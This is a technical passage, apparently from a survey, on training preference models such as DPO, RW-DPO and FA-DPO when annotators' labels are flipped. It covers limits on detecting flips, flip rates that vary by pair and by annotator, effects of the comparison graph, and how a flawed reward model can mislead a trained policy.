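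Im and Li use this equivalence to extend their theorem from flipped labels to labels drawn at random according to the reward gap. They replace the varying probabilities with a single equivalent flip rate, calculated from how tight their clusters are and the angle between them. In their high-dimensional setting, this changes the results only slightly. Real datasets mix close and distant pairs, so no single rate describes how often sincere choices differ from the majority's.

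### What one label can reveal about a flip

RW-DPO, published in October 2026, tries to identify which individual labels are flips. Luo and colleagues first prove a limit on how well any method can do this. Suppose someone knows a pair's true reward gap s exactly and sees one label. Without a flip, the label favors the better response with probability σ(|s|). With a flip, it does so with probability 1 − σ(|s|). If a flip is as likely as not beforehand, the best rule is to call the label a flip whenever it favors the worse response. That rule errs with probability

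1/(1 + exp(|s|)).

Flips are usually rarer than that. At a lower flip rate ε, the best possible error is the smaller of ε and 1/(1 + exp(|s|)), because someone who never calls a label a flip is wrong with probability ε. The table shows both cases and the share of labels for the worse response that are flips.

| True reward gap | Best error, even odds of a flip | Best error, 20% flips | Flips among labels for the worse response, 20% flips |
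|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 65% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 93% |

At a gap of 1, a label for the worse response is more likely to be a sincere choice than a mistake, so reversing it would usually make the data worse.

More data does not remove this limit, because the limit holds even when the gap is known. A second annotator would not help either, because their choice is a separate draw and carries no information about whether the first annotator made a mistake. Asking the first annotator again might help.

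Finding every flip in a dataset is harder still. For large gaps, the error on each pair is about exp(−|s|), so n pairs with the same gap produce about n·exp(−|s|) mistakes. That number falls to one only when the gap reaches log n. For 20,000 comparisons, log n is 9.9, a gap at which the better response wins 99.995% of clean comparisons. If every gap is at least 1.5 times log n, the chance of any mistake is at most 1/√n.

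Luo and colleagues also prove a converse for the case where each label has even odds of being flipped. If a fixed share of the comparisons have gaps below a fixed limit, the chance of recovering every flip goes to zero as the dataset grows. With 1,000 pairs that each have a gap of 4, the best method makes 18 mistakes on average, and its chance of making none is about one in 80 million.

The corrected loss is not subject to this limit because it never decides which labels are wrong.

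### RW-DPO's reliability weights

RW-DPO gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability u = σ(z), the likelihood of the label is

w·u + (1 − w)(1 − u).

A weight w of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 1/2 makes the label irrelevant, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. If the weights could vary freely, the best fit for any model would set w to 1 wherever the model agrees with the label and to 0 wherever it disagrees. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty for moving w away from 1. The penalty rises at first, so labels that the model mildly contradicts keep their full weight, and then levels off, so the penalty for a complete reversal is finite.

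Training starts from an ordinary DPO fit and alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. For the weights, RW-DPO divides each margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation. If the model contradicts a label by t of these units, the formula for the first update simplifies to

w = (1 − exp(−c))/(1 − exp(−t)),

capped at 1, where c is the cut below which a label keeps its full weight. At c = 0.85, the value in the language-model experiment, w is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.66 at t = 2 and 0.58 at t = 4. Later updates can lower the weights further. With the settings for the language model, though, they stay above 1/2, so RW-DPO weakens suspect labels there without reversing any.

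Luo and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, RW-DPO recovers the direction of the true parameters and identifies the flipped labels on clear-cut pairs, even if a fixed share of labels is wrong. The theorem requires the reward gaps to grow faster than log n as the dataset grows. Real data do not meet this condition, because collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't widen the gaps. The theorem also does not cover the settings in the language-model experiment.

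RW-DPO also needs the initial DPO fit to point in roughly the right direction. Suppose annotators always choose the longer response, even when it is worse. The flipped labels may be a minority, but DPO still learns to prefer length, and RW-DPO stays near that solution because the flipped labels agree with the model.

Flips on close pairs instead affect the estimated scale of the rewards. Clear-cut comparisons determine the direction of the parameters, but only close ones show how large the rewards are, because only their labels vary between annotators. A flip on a close pair looks exactly like a sincere minority choice. Luo and colleagues conclude that if a fixed share of close pairs have flipped labels, every estimate of this scale is biased, including their own.

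In the simulations, RW-DPO handled some types of flip much better than others. When 5% or 10% of labels were flipped, all on pairs with true gaps of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and only 0.8% of the correct labels. When the flips instead depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the average angle between the fitted and true parameters was 0.566 radians for RW-DPO and 0.591 for DPO. Training on clean labels gave 0.153, so RW-DPO removed only about 6% of the angular error that the flips added to DPO.

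Qwen2.5-1.5B, the language model in the experiment, was worse at detecting flipped pairs than the simulated models. With random flips in 10% to 30% of the data, RW-DPO flagged 30% to 31% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the others. At most half of its flags were correct, which is a good reason to weaken suspect labels instead of reversing them.

### When the flip rate varies from pair to pair

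Menon and colleagues ask what survives when each input has its own flip rate. For response pairs, let ε(a, b) be the flip rate of one pair, and suppose it is the same whichever response the annotator sincerely prefers. Then

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε(a, b))(p − 1/2).

If every pair's flip rate is below 1/2, flips don't change the majority preference on any pair, however unevenly they are spread. A model that can score each pair freely, trained on unlimited data with any classification-calibrated loss, will therefore choose the right winners. A model's excess error on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ε_max) times its excess error on observed labels, where ε_max is the highest flip rate on any pair. At ε_max = 0.45, the factor is 10.

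The guarantee covers only which response wins more than half the time. A developer who wants to keep pairs with a clean preference of at least 80% would need a cutoff of 0.8 − 0.6ε(a, b) on the observed win probability. That is 0.77 for a pair with 5% flips and 0.59 for one with 35%, so no single cutoff works for all pairs. DPO has the same problem because it uses the size of every preference as well as its direction.

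Uneven flips can also change which preferences look strongest. Suppose that 70% of annotators sincerely prefer one of two recipes, and 5% of the labels for that pair flip. Suppose also that 95% would prefer the one of two proofs that has no subtle error, but 35% of the labels flip because annotators misread the proofs. The observed win probabilities are then 0.68 for the preferred recipe and 0.635 for the correct proof. Minimizing the logistic loss therefore produces a larger reward gap for the recipes (0.75) than for the proofs (0.55), although the clean gaps are 0.85 for the recipes and 2.94 for the proofs.

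Menon and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the flip rate never rises as the win probability p moves away from 1/2, meaning that annotators make no more errors on clear-cut pairs than on close ones. Their counterexample for when this condition fails uses a flip rate of p/2. It does not carry over directly to preference data, because swapping the responses turns p into 1 − p but leaves the pair's flip rate unchanged. The recipes and proofs show that the problem can still occur in preference data.

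When the error rate depends only on the reward gap and never rises with it, the observed win probability still rises with the gap, but along a different curve from the logistic one. The Isotron, an algorithm for linear models, learns this curve together with the weights. Menon and colleagues tested it on telling handwritten sixes from sevens, with more flips near the boundary between them. With about 45% of labels flipped, the Isotron reached 80.9% accuracy on clean test labels and ridge regression reached 68.7%. At 16% the two were almost equal. On a separate task with zeros and nines and 12% of labels flipped, ridge regression reached 98.5% and the Isotron 97.0%, so learning the curve can also reduce accuracy.

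If the clean curve were known, each pair's flip rate would be (q − p)/(1 − 2p). But this formula is least reliable on close pairs, where flips may concentrate. At p = 0.55, an error of one percentage point in q changes the estimated flip rate by 10 percentage points. At p = 0.5, the formula gives 0/0, because flips leave an even split unchanged.

All of these results assume a flexible model. With a linear scorer, even symmetric losses are no longer exactly robust when flip rates vary across pairs. A single flip rate doesn't change the direction of m, the average winner-minus-loser vector. Varying rates multiply each pair's contribution to m by its own factor, 1 − 2ε(a, b), so m and the unhinged loss's solution can turn towards the features of the pairs with fewer errors.

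A weaker guarantee from Ghosh and colleagues still holds for restricted models. The clean loss after training on flipped labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ε_max) times the lowest clean loss the model class can reach. If that lowest value is 0.15 for the sigmoid loss and ε_max is 0.35, the bound is 0.5, the same loss as a model that gives every pair a margin of zero.

### A single-rate correction on close and distant pairs

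Suppose half of the pairs in a dataset are close, with a clean win probability of 0.6 and a flip rate of 0.3. The other half are distant, with a clean win probability of 0.8 and a flip rate of 0.1. A random audit would find the average flip rate, 0.2. The table gives the reward gap that each loss fits if the model can score the two groups separately.

| | Close pairs | Distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
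| Observed win probability | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Clean reward gap | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| Gap under the ordinary loss | 0.16 | 1.05 |
| Gap under the corrected loss, rate 0.2 | 0.27 | 2.20 |
| Gap under the corrected loss, rate 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.39 |

A correction that uses the average flip rate is too weak for close pairs and too strong for distant ones. The clean gap is 3.4 times as large for distant pairs as for close ones. This ratio rises to 6.5 under the ordinary loss and 8.2 under the corrected loss, so the correction makes the distortion worse. At β = 0.1, the trained policy's odds are about a quarter of what they should be on close pairs and thousands of times too high on distant pairs.

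Correcting with the lower rate of 0.1 restores the clean gap on distant pairs but only about half of it on close ones. A developer who suspects that flips cluster on close pairs should therefore use the rate from clear-cut pairs. That rate underestimates the average flip rate, but the remaining error only makes the policy too cautious on pairs where the choice matters least.

### FA-DPO's flip probability for each pair

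Giving each pair its own rate would avoid this compromise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (FA-DPO) uses the forward-corrected likelihood with a separate rate for each pair:

−log((1 − ε(a, b))u + ε(a, b)(1 − u)),

where u is again the model's probability for the recorded winner. Its logistic regression for ε(a, b) takes three features of the pair: the responses' lengths, their log-probabilities under the current policy, and their implicit rewards. It uses the average and the absolute difference of each, so the predicted rate does not depend on which response the dataset records as the winner. If the predicted rate is above 1/2, the gradient changes direction and training pushes towards the recorded loser.

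The paper's consistency theorem states that minimizing this loss on flipped labels gives the same model as minimizing DPO's loss on clean ones. It requires the true flip probability of every pair, with none equal to 1/2, and a model flexible enough to match the clean win probabilities. A separate theorem shows that gradient descent quickly finds the right logistic regression for the flip probabilities, but it assumes that the clean win probabilities are already known. Neither theorem covers the actual procedure, which estimates the flip probabilities and the clean win probabilities together. The proof of the second theorem also requires every clean win probability to be at least a fixed distance from 1/2, which excludes the closest pairs.

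Estimating win probabilities and flip rates together is also ambiguous. A win probability of 0.8 with a flip rate of 0.1 gives the same observed probability, 0.74, as a win probability of 0.2 with a flip rate of 0.9. FA-DPO relies on the policy's early training to favor the first explanation, and it trains the flip model before alternating between the flip model and the policy. On Golden HH with 20% flips, accuracy was between 77% and 85% without this warm-up, depending on the number of steps per round, and between 97% and 99% with it.

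The table gives Pythia-1B's accuracy on clean test pairs, in percent, at three overall flip rates.

| Method | UltraFeedback, 0% | 20% | 40% | Golden HH, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 58.6 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 | 96.8 | 87.8 | 56.8 |
| ROPO | 70.8 | 58.9 | 54.1 | 98.8 | 82.9 | 62.0 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 |

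FA-DPO loses almost no accuracy when 40% of labels are flipped, but this is less remarkable than it would be with random flips. A second logistic model on the same kinds of features scored each pair, and the experimenters reversed the label of every pair that scored above 0.8. Each pair's features therefore fixed its flip rate at either 0 or 1. A method that learns this rule can undo the flips almost completely, while the other methods assume flip rates below 1/2 and fail as the theory predicts. The experimenters did handicap FA-DPO by giving its flip model only the length features.

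The FA-DPO experiments on UltraFeedback excluded pairs whose two scores were within half a point of each other before injecting flips. The results are good evidence that FA-DPO can find errors that follow a simple rule on clear-cut pairs, but they don't test flips that concentrate on close ones. Evaluator bias can also push flip rates above 1/2 on some pairs, and no method discussed here can correct that bias without outside information about which pairs it affects.

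## Comparisons that are not independent, and policies that leave the training data

Flip rates that vary from pair to pair are only one way preference data depart from the classical theory. Classical bounds also assume that examples are independent, that all annotators have the same flip rate, and that the model is tested on new examples from the distribution it was trained on. Preference data often violate all three assumptions.

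### Six pairs from four responses

A developer who samples four responses to a prompt, a, b, c and d, and compares each with every other gets six pairs. At most two of those pairs can be chosen without repeating a response, such as a with b and c with d. If a model scores response a too high, it is prone to errors on all three pairs that contain a.

Four responses to one prompt form six pairs, and each pair shares a response with four of the other five. If ρ is the correlation between the losses on two pairs that share a response, the variance of the average loss is (1 + 4ρ)/6 times the variance of a single loss, so the six pairs are equivalent to 6/(1 + 4ρ) independent ones. For independently sampled responses, ρ lies between 0 and 1/2, so the effective sample size is between two and six pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues drew their 10,000 film-review pairs from groups of four. If every group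 had supplied all six of its pairs, the data would be equivalent to between 3,333 and 10,000 independent pairs, and an error bound proportional to 1/√n could be up to 1.7 times as wide as one calculated with n = 10,000. All six pairs also share a prompt, so the number of prompts may matter more for performance on new prompts.

When four responses are compared in all six pairs, the label flips can still be independent if annotators judge each pair separately. But if an annotator ranks the four responses and swaps the best with the worst, that mistake reverses five of the six labels. If the labels come from ratings, one wrong rating can reverse the labels of all three pairs that contain that response. The corrected loss stays unbiased in these cases, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are independent. But its variance grows by up to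 a factor of three if flips always come in groups of three.

### How far one flip spreads

Overlap between pairs also helps, because several labels then give information about each response. The size of the benefit depends on the comparison graph, which has a node for each response and a link between any two that annotators compared.

*Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) treats this graph as an electrical network. Each label is a wire with conductance p(1 − p), where p is the clean win probability, and the conductances of labels on the same pair add. The effective resistance between two responses is the voltage difference when one unit of current enters at one and leaves at the other. With enough labels, this resistance is approximately the variance of the fitted reward gap. One label's error acts like a current that enters at one of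 the two responses it compares and leaves at the other, and the resulting voltages are the errors in the scores. Reversing a label changes that current by one unit.

In this example, annotators give 60 labels comparing four equally good responses, a, b, c and d. In a chain, they compare a with b, b with c, and c with d, 20 times each. In a complete graph, they compare all six pairs 10 times each. Every label has conductance 1/4. The table shows the standard errors of the fitted gaps on clean labels, and the approximate shift in each gap when one label between b and c is reversed.

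| | Chain | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap between a and b | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Standard error of the gap between a and d | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Shift in the gap between b and c | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Shift in the gap between a and b | 0 | 0.10 |
| Shift in the gap between a and d | 0.20 | 0 |

In the chain, the flip moves every gap that crosses the link between b and c by the full amount, because no other comparison connects the two halves. In the complete graph, the other paths between b and c reduce the shifts, and the gap between a and d doesn't move. The corrected loss multiplies these shifts by its usual factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.67 at ε = 0.2.

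With K equally good responses and a fixed number of labels, the variance of the estimated gap between the two ends of a chain is K − 1 times the variance in a complete graph. For 100 responses, the chain needs 99 times as many labels to reach the same variance. But a complete graph isn't necessary. Chen considers responses in a line, each compared with its r nearest neighbors on either side, and finds that distant responses are almost as easy to compare as nearby ones once r is about √K. For 10,000 responses, that means about 100 neighbors on each side.

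Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove an error bound for any sufficiently well-connected graph, with one term for the effective resistance between two responses and another for the connectivity of the whole graph. If annotators compare each pair at most once, the effective resistance is close to 1/d₁ + 1/d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of comparisons that include each response, so it hardly matters whether annotators compared the two directly. The theorem assumes that outcomes are independent given the graph, so it doesn't cover several labels taken from one ranking.

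These results also depend on the Bradley–Terry model to infer how two items compare from a chain of comparisons linking them. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that a connected comparison graph is enough for consistent estimation under such a model, but not under weaker assumptions about how the ranking of the items affects win probabilities. When some labels are flipped, the labels no longer follow the Bradley–Terry curve, so without a correction, estimates along a chain have a bias that more labels don't remove.

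The standard error between a and b is the same in the table's two designs, which illustrates a general result. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove that, for any connected comparison graph, the squared error measured on the compared pairs is proportional to the number of items divided by the number of comparisons. Their bound on the error in the scores gets worse as the graph becomes less connected. A model can therefore predict the kinds of comparison in its dataset well and still estimate the scores poorly.

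Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt and one label per pair, so their comparison graph consists of isolated links. If every response had its own free score, no finite fit would exist, because one response in each pair never wins. Only the model's shared features connect the pairs. For log-linear policies, the winner-minus-loser feature vector v replaces the link, and the coverage number κ measures how badly the sampled pairs can underrepresent a feature direction that another policy uses.

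### A flip rate for each annotator

Annotators also differ in how often they err. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) presents Crowd-BT, which uses the forward-corrected likelihood with a separate flip rate ε_k for each annotator k, whereas FA-DPO has one rate per pair. When the model scores two items equally, a label's effect on the scores is proportional to 1 − 2ε_k, so it is strong for a careful annotator, zero for one who clicks at random, and reversed for one who is wrong more than half the time. The method alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the rates.

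Other models, including several baselines in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), instead assign each annotator a precision, so annotators with low precision get little weight. Chen and colleagues object that such a variance term cannot distinguish someone who answers at random from someone who has misunderstood the instructions and is usually wrong.

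Crowd-BT can work even when annotators do not label the same pairs. In a simulation with 100 annotators, 100 items and 4,000 labels, the estimated annotator rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones when each pair had only one label. The scores put 94.6% of item pairs in the right order, against 84.9% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When the 4,000 labels covered only 200 pairs, with 20 labels each, the correlation was 0.97, but accuracy fell to 80.3%, probably because 200 pairs connect 100 items only sparsely.

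The annotators do need to judge items that others have judged. As with FA-DPO, replacing every ε_k with 1 − ε_k and reversing the sign of every score leaves the likelihood unchanged. If two groups of annotators share no items or model features, this reversal can be applied to each group separately, so knowing that one group is reliable doesn't help determine whether the other is. In a dataset with two responses per prompt, the link between annotators has to come from the reward model's shared features. If one person labels all the proofs and nobody else labels anything similar, their errors are hard to separate from the quality of the proofs.

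Three annotators' flip rates can be estimated without a reward model if every comparison has a certain winner and every two annotators label some of the same comparisons. If two annotators err independently, twice their agreement rate minus one equals (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂), where ε₁ and ε₂ are their flip rates. That one product cannot determine both rates, but adding a third annotator gives three products, which determine all three rates if each annotator is right more often than not. For example, agreement rates of 86% between the first and second annotators, 68% between the first and third, and 66% between the second and third imply flip rates of 5%, 10% and 30%. If the annotators see similar comparisons, sincere disagreement shrinks all three products by the same factor, so the estimates still rank the annotators correctly but make them look less reliable than they are.

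Estimating each annotator's flip rate takes many labels. In Chen and colleagues' test on real data, 624 people compared the reading difficulty of documents and supplied about 20 labels each, 12,728 in total. Even with the correct answers known, estimating a flip rate of 0.2 from 20 labels gives a standard error of 9 percentage points. Crowd-BT estimated that about half of the annotators never erred, which may be partly because it had so little data on each person. It put 69.6% of document pairs in the right order, against 68.0% for the ordinary model, a small gain for a crowd already known to be fairly reliable.

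### Annotators who are wrong more than half the time

If each pair goes to an annotator at random, the annotators' different error rates act as a single flip rate equal to their average. Suppose 80% of the annotators err 10% of the time and 20% err 90% of the time. The average flip rate is 0.26, and the corrected loss at that rate is unbiased even though some annotators are usually wrong. But using the average loses information. On a close pair, a label with flip rate ε carries (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a clean one, which is 0.23 at the average rate. If the developer knew each annotator's rate, this fraction would average 0.64, so the averaged correction needs 2.8 times as much data.

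The average works only while it stays below 1/2. In another simulation by Chen and colleagues, ten annotators labeled each of 400 pairs. The table gives the share of item pairs that each method ordered correctly. One version of Crowd-BT initially assumes every annotator is perfect, and the other starts from each annotator's accuracy on five pairs with known answers.

| Average share of correct labels | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, everyone perfect at the start | Crowd-BT, five known pairs |
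|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 50% | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 33% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

At 50%, a correction based on the average has no signal to rescale, because 1 − 2ε is zero. Crowd-BT still recovers most of the order, since individual annotators are informative even when their errors cancel in the average. Initializing it with perfect annotators probably succeeded because the sample happened to slightly favor the correct order. At 33%, the same initialization leads to the reversed order and does worse than the ordinary model, but five known pairs are enough to correct it.

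An average flip rate below 1/2 can still be too high if annotators specialize. Suppose the average is 0.2, but one annotator with a flip rate of 0.7 labels all the coding prompts. A response that wins 90% of clean comparisons on those prompts wins 34% of recorded ones. Correcting the loss with a flip rate of 0.2 lowers the fitted win probability to 23%, which strengthens the reversed preference. Assigning prompts to annotators at random prevents this. Position bias can also differ between annotators. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) describes annotators who click one side more often than the other. If the response order is random, this bias becomes part of each annotator's flip rate.

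### High pair accuracy and low reward

A bound on classification error barely constrains the reward of a trained policy, even when pairs are independent and flip rates are known, as the earlier example of a rare response with an inflated score showed. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that pairs come from the reference policy because it is hard to sample them from the optimal policy that training is meant to find.

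Training can even leave the policy worse than it was at the start. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and a reward model learns the scores of a and b exactly but gives c too high a score:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward | Trained policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.2% |
| b | 49% | 0 | 0 | about 0% |
| c | 1% | 0.2 | 2 | 99.8% |

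Of the pairs with two different responses, 96.1% compare a with b, 2.0% compare a with c, and 1.9% compare b with c. The model misorders only a and c, so it orders 98% of these pairs correctly. But training gives c nearly all the probability, and the policy's average true reward is 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the reference policy and almost 1 for the optimal policy.

Another reward model might score a, b and c as 1, 0 and −1. It misorders only b and c, so it also gets 98% of pairs right, but its policy almost always chooses a and earns a reward of nearly 1. No bound on the share of misordered pairs can distinguish these two models. This limitation applies to Natarajan and colleagues' theorem for the corrected loss and to the corresponding bounds for symmetric losses. SymPO's policy-improvement argument avoids it only by requiring the whole order to be correct.

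Classification error limits the loss of reward only when the policy stays close to the reference. If W is the largest factor by which training raises any response's probability, a set of responses with reference probability δ has probability at most Wδ after training. W is at most exp(R/β), where R is the range of fitted rewards. In the example R is 2, so W is at most 7.4 at β = 1 and about 490 million at β = 0.1. At β = 1, the policy trained on the same faulty reward model gives c a probability of only 3.8% and gets a reward of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for the optimal policy at that β.

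The rare response also has the least certain score. Among 100 comparisons of different responses, c appears in about four. The effective-resistance formula gives a standard error of about 1.1 for the fitted gap between a and c on clean labels, and the corrected loss raises this to about 1.8 with 20% flips. These figures are rough for so few labels, but they imply that an error of 1.8, as in the example, would not be unusual. When many rare responses have scores this uncertain, some scores will be far too high, and a small β moves the policy towards those responses.

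Comparing the trained policy's responses with the reference policy's would expose the mistake. In the example, about half of those comparisons would be between c and a. With 20% of labels flipped, the reward model predicts that c would win 64% of the recorded comparisons, but it would actually win 39%. About 50 labels on that pair would be enough to detect the difference. The original data has only two such labels in every 100 comparisons.
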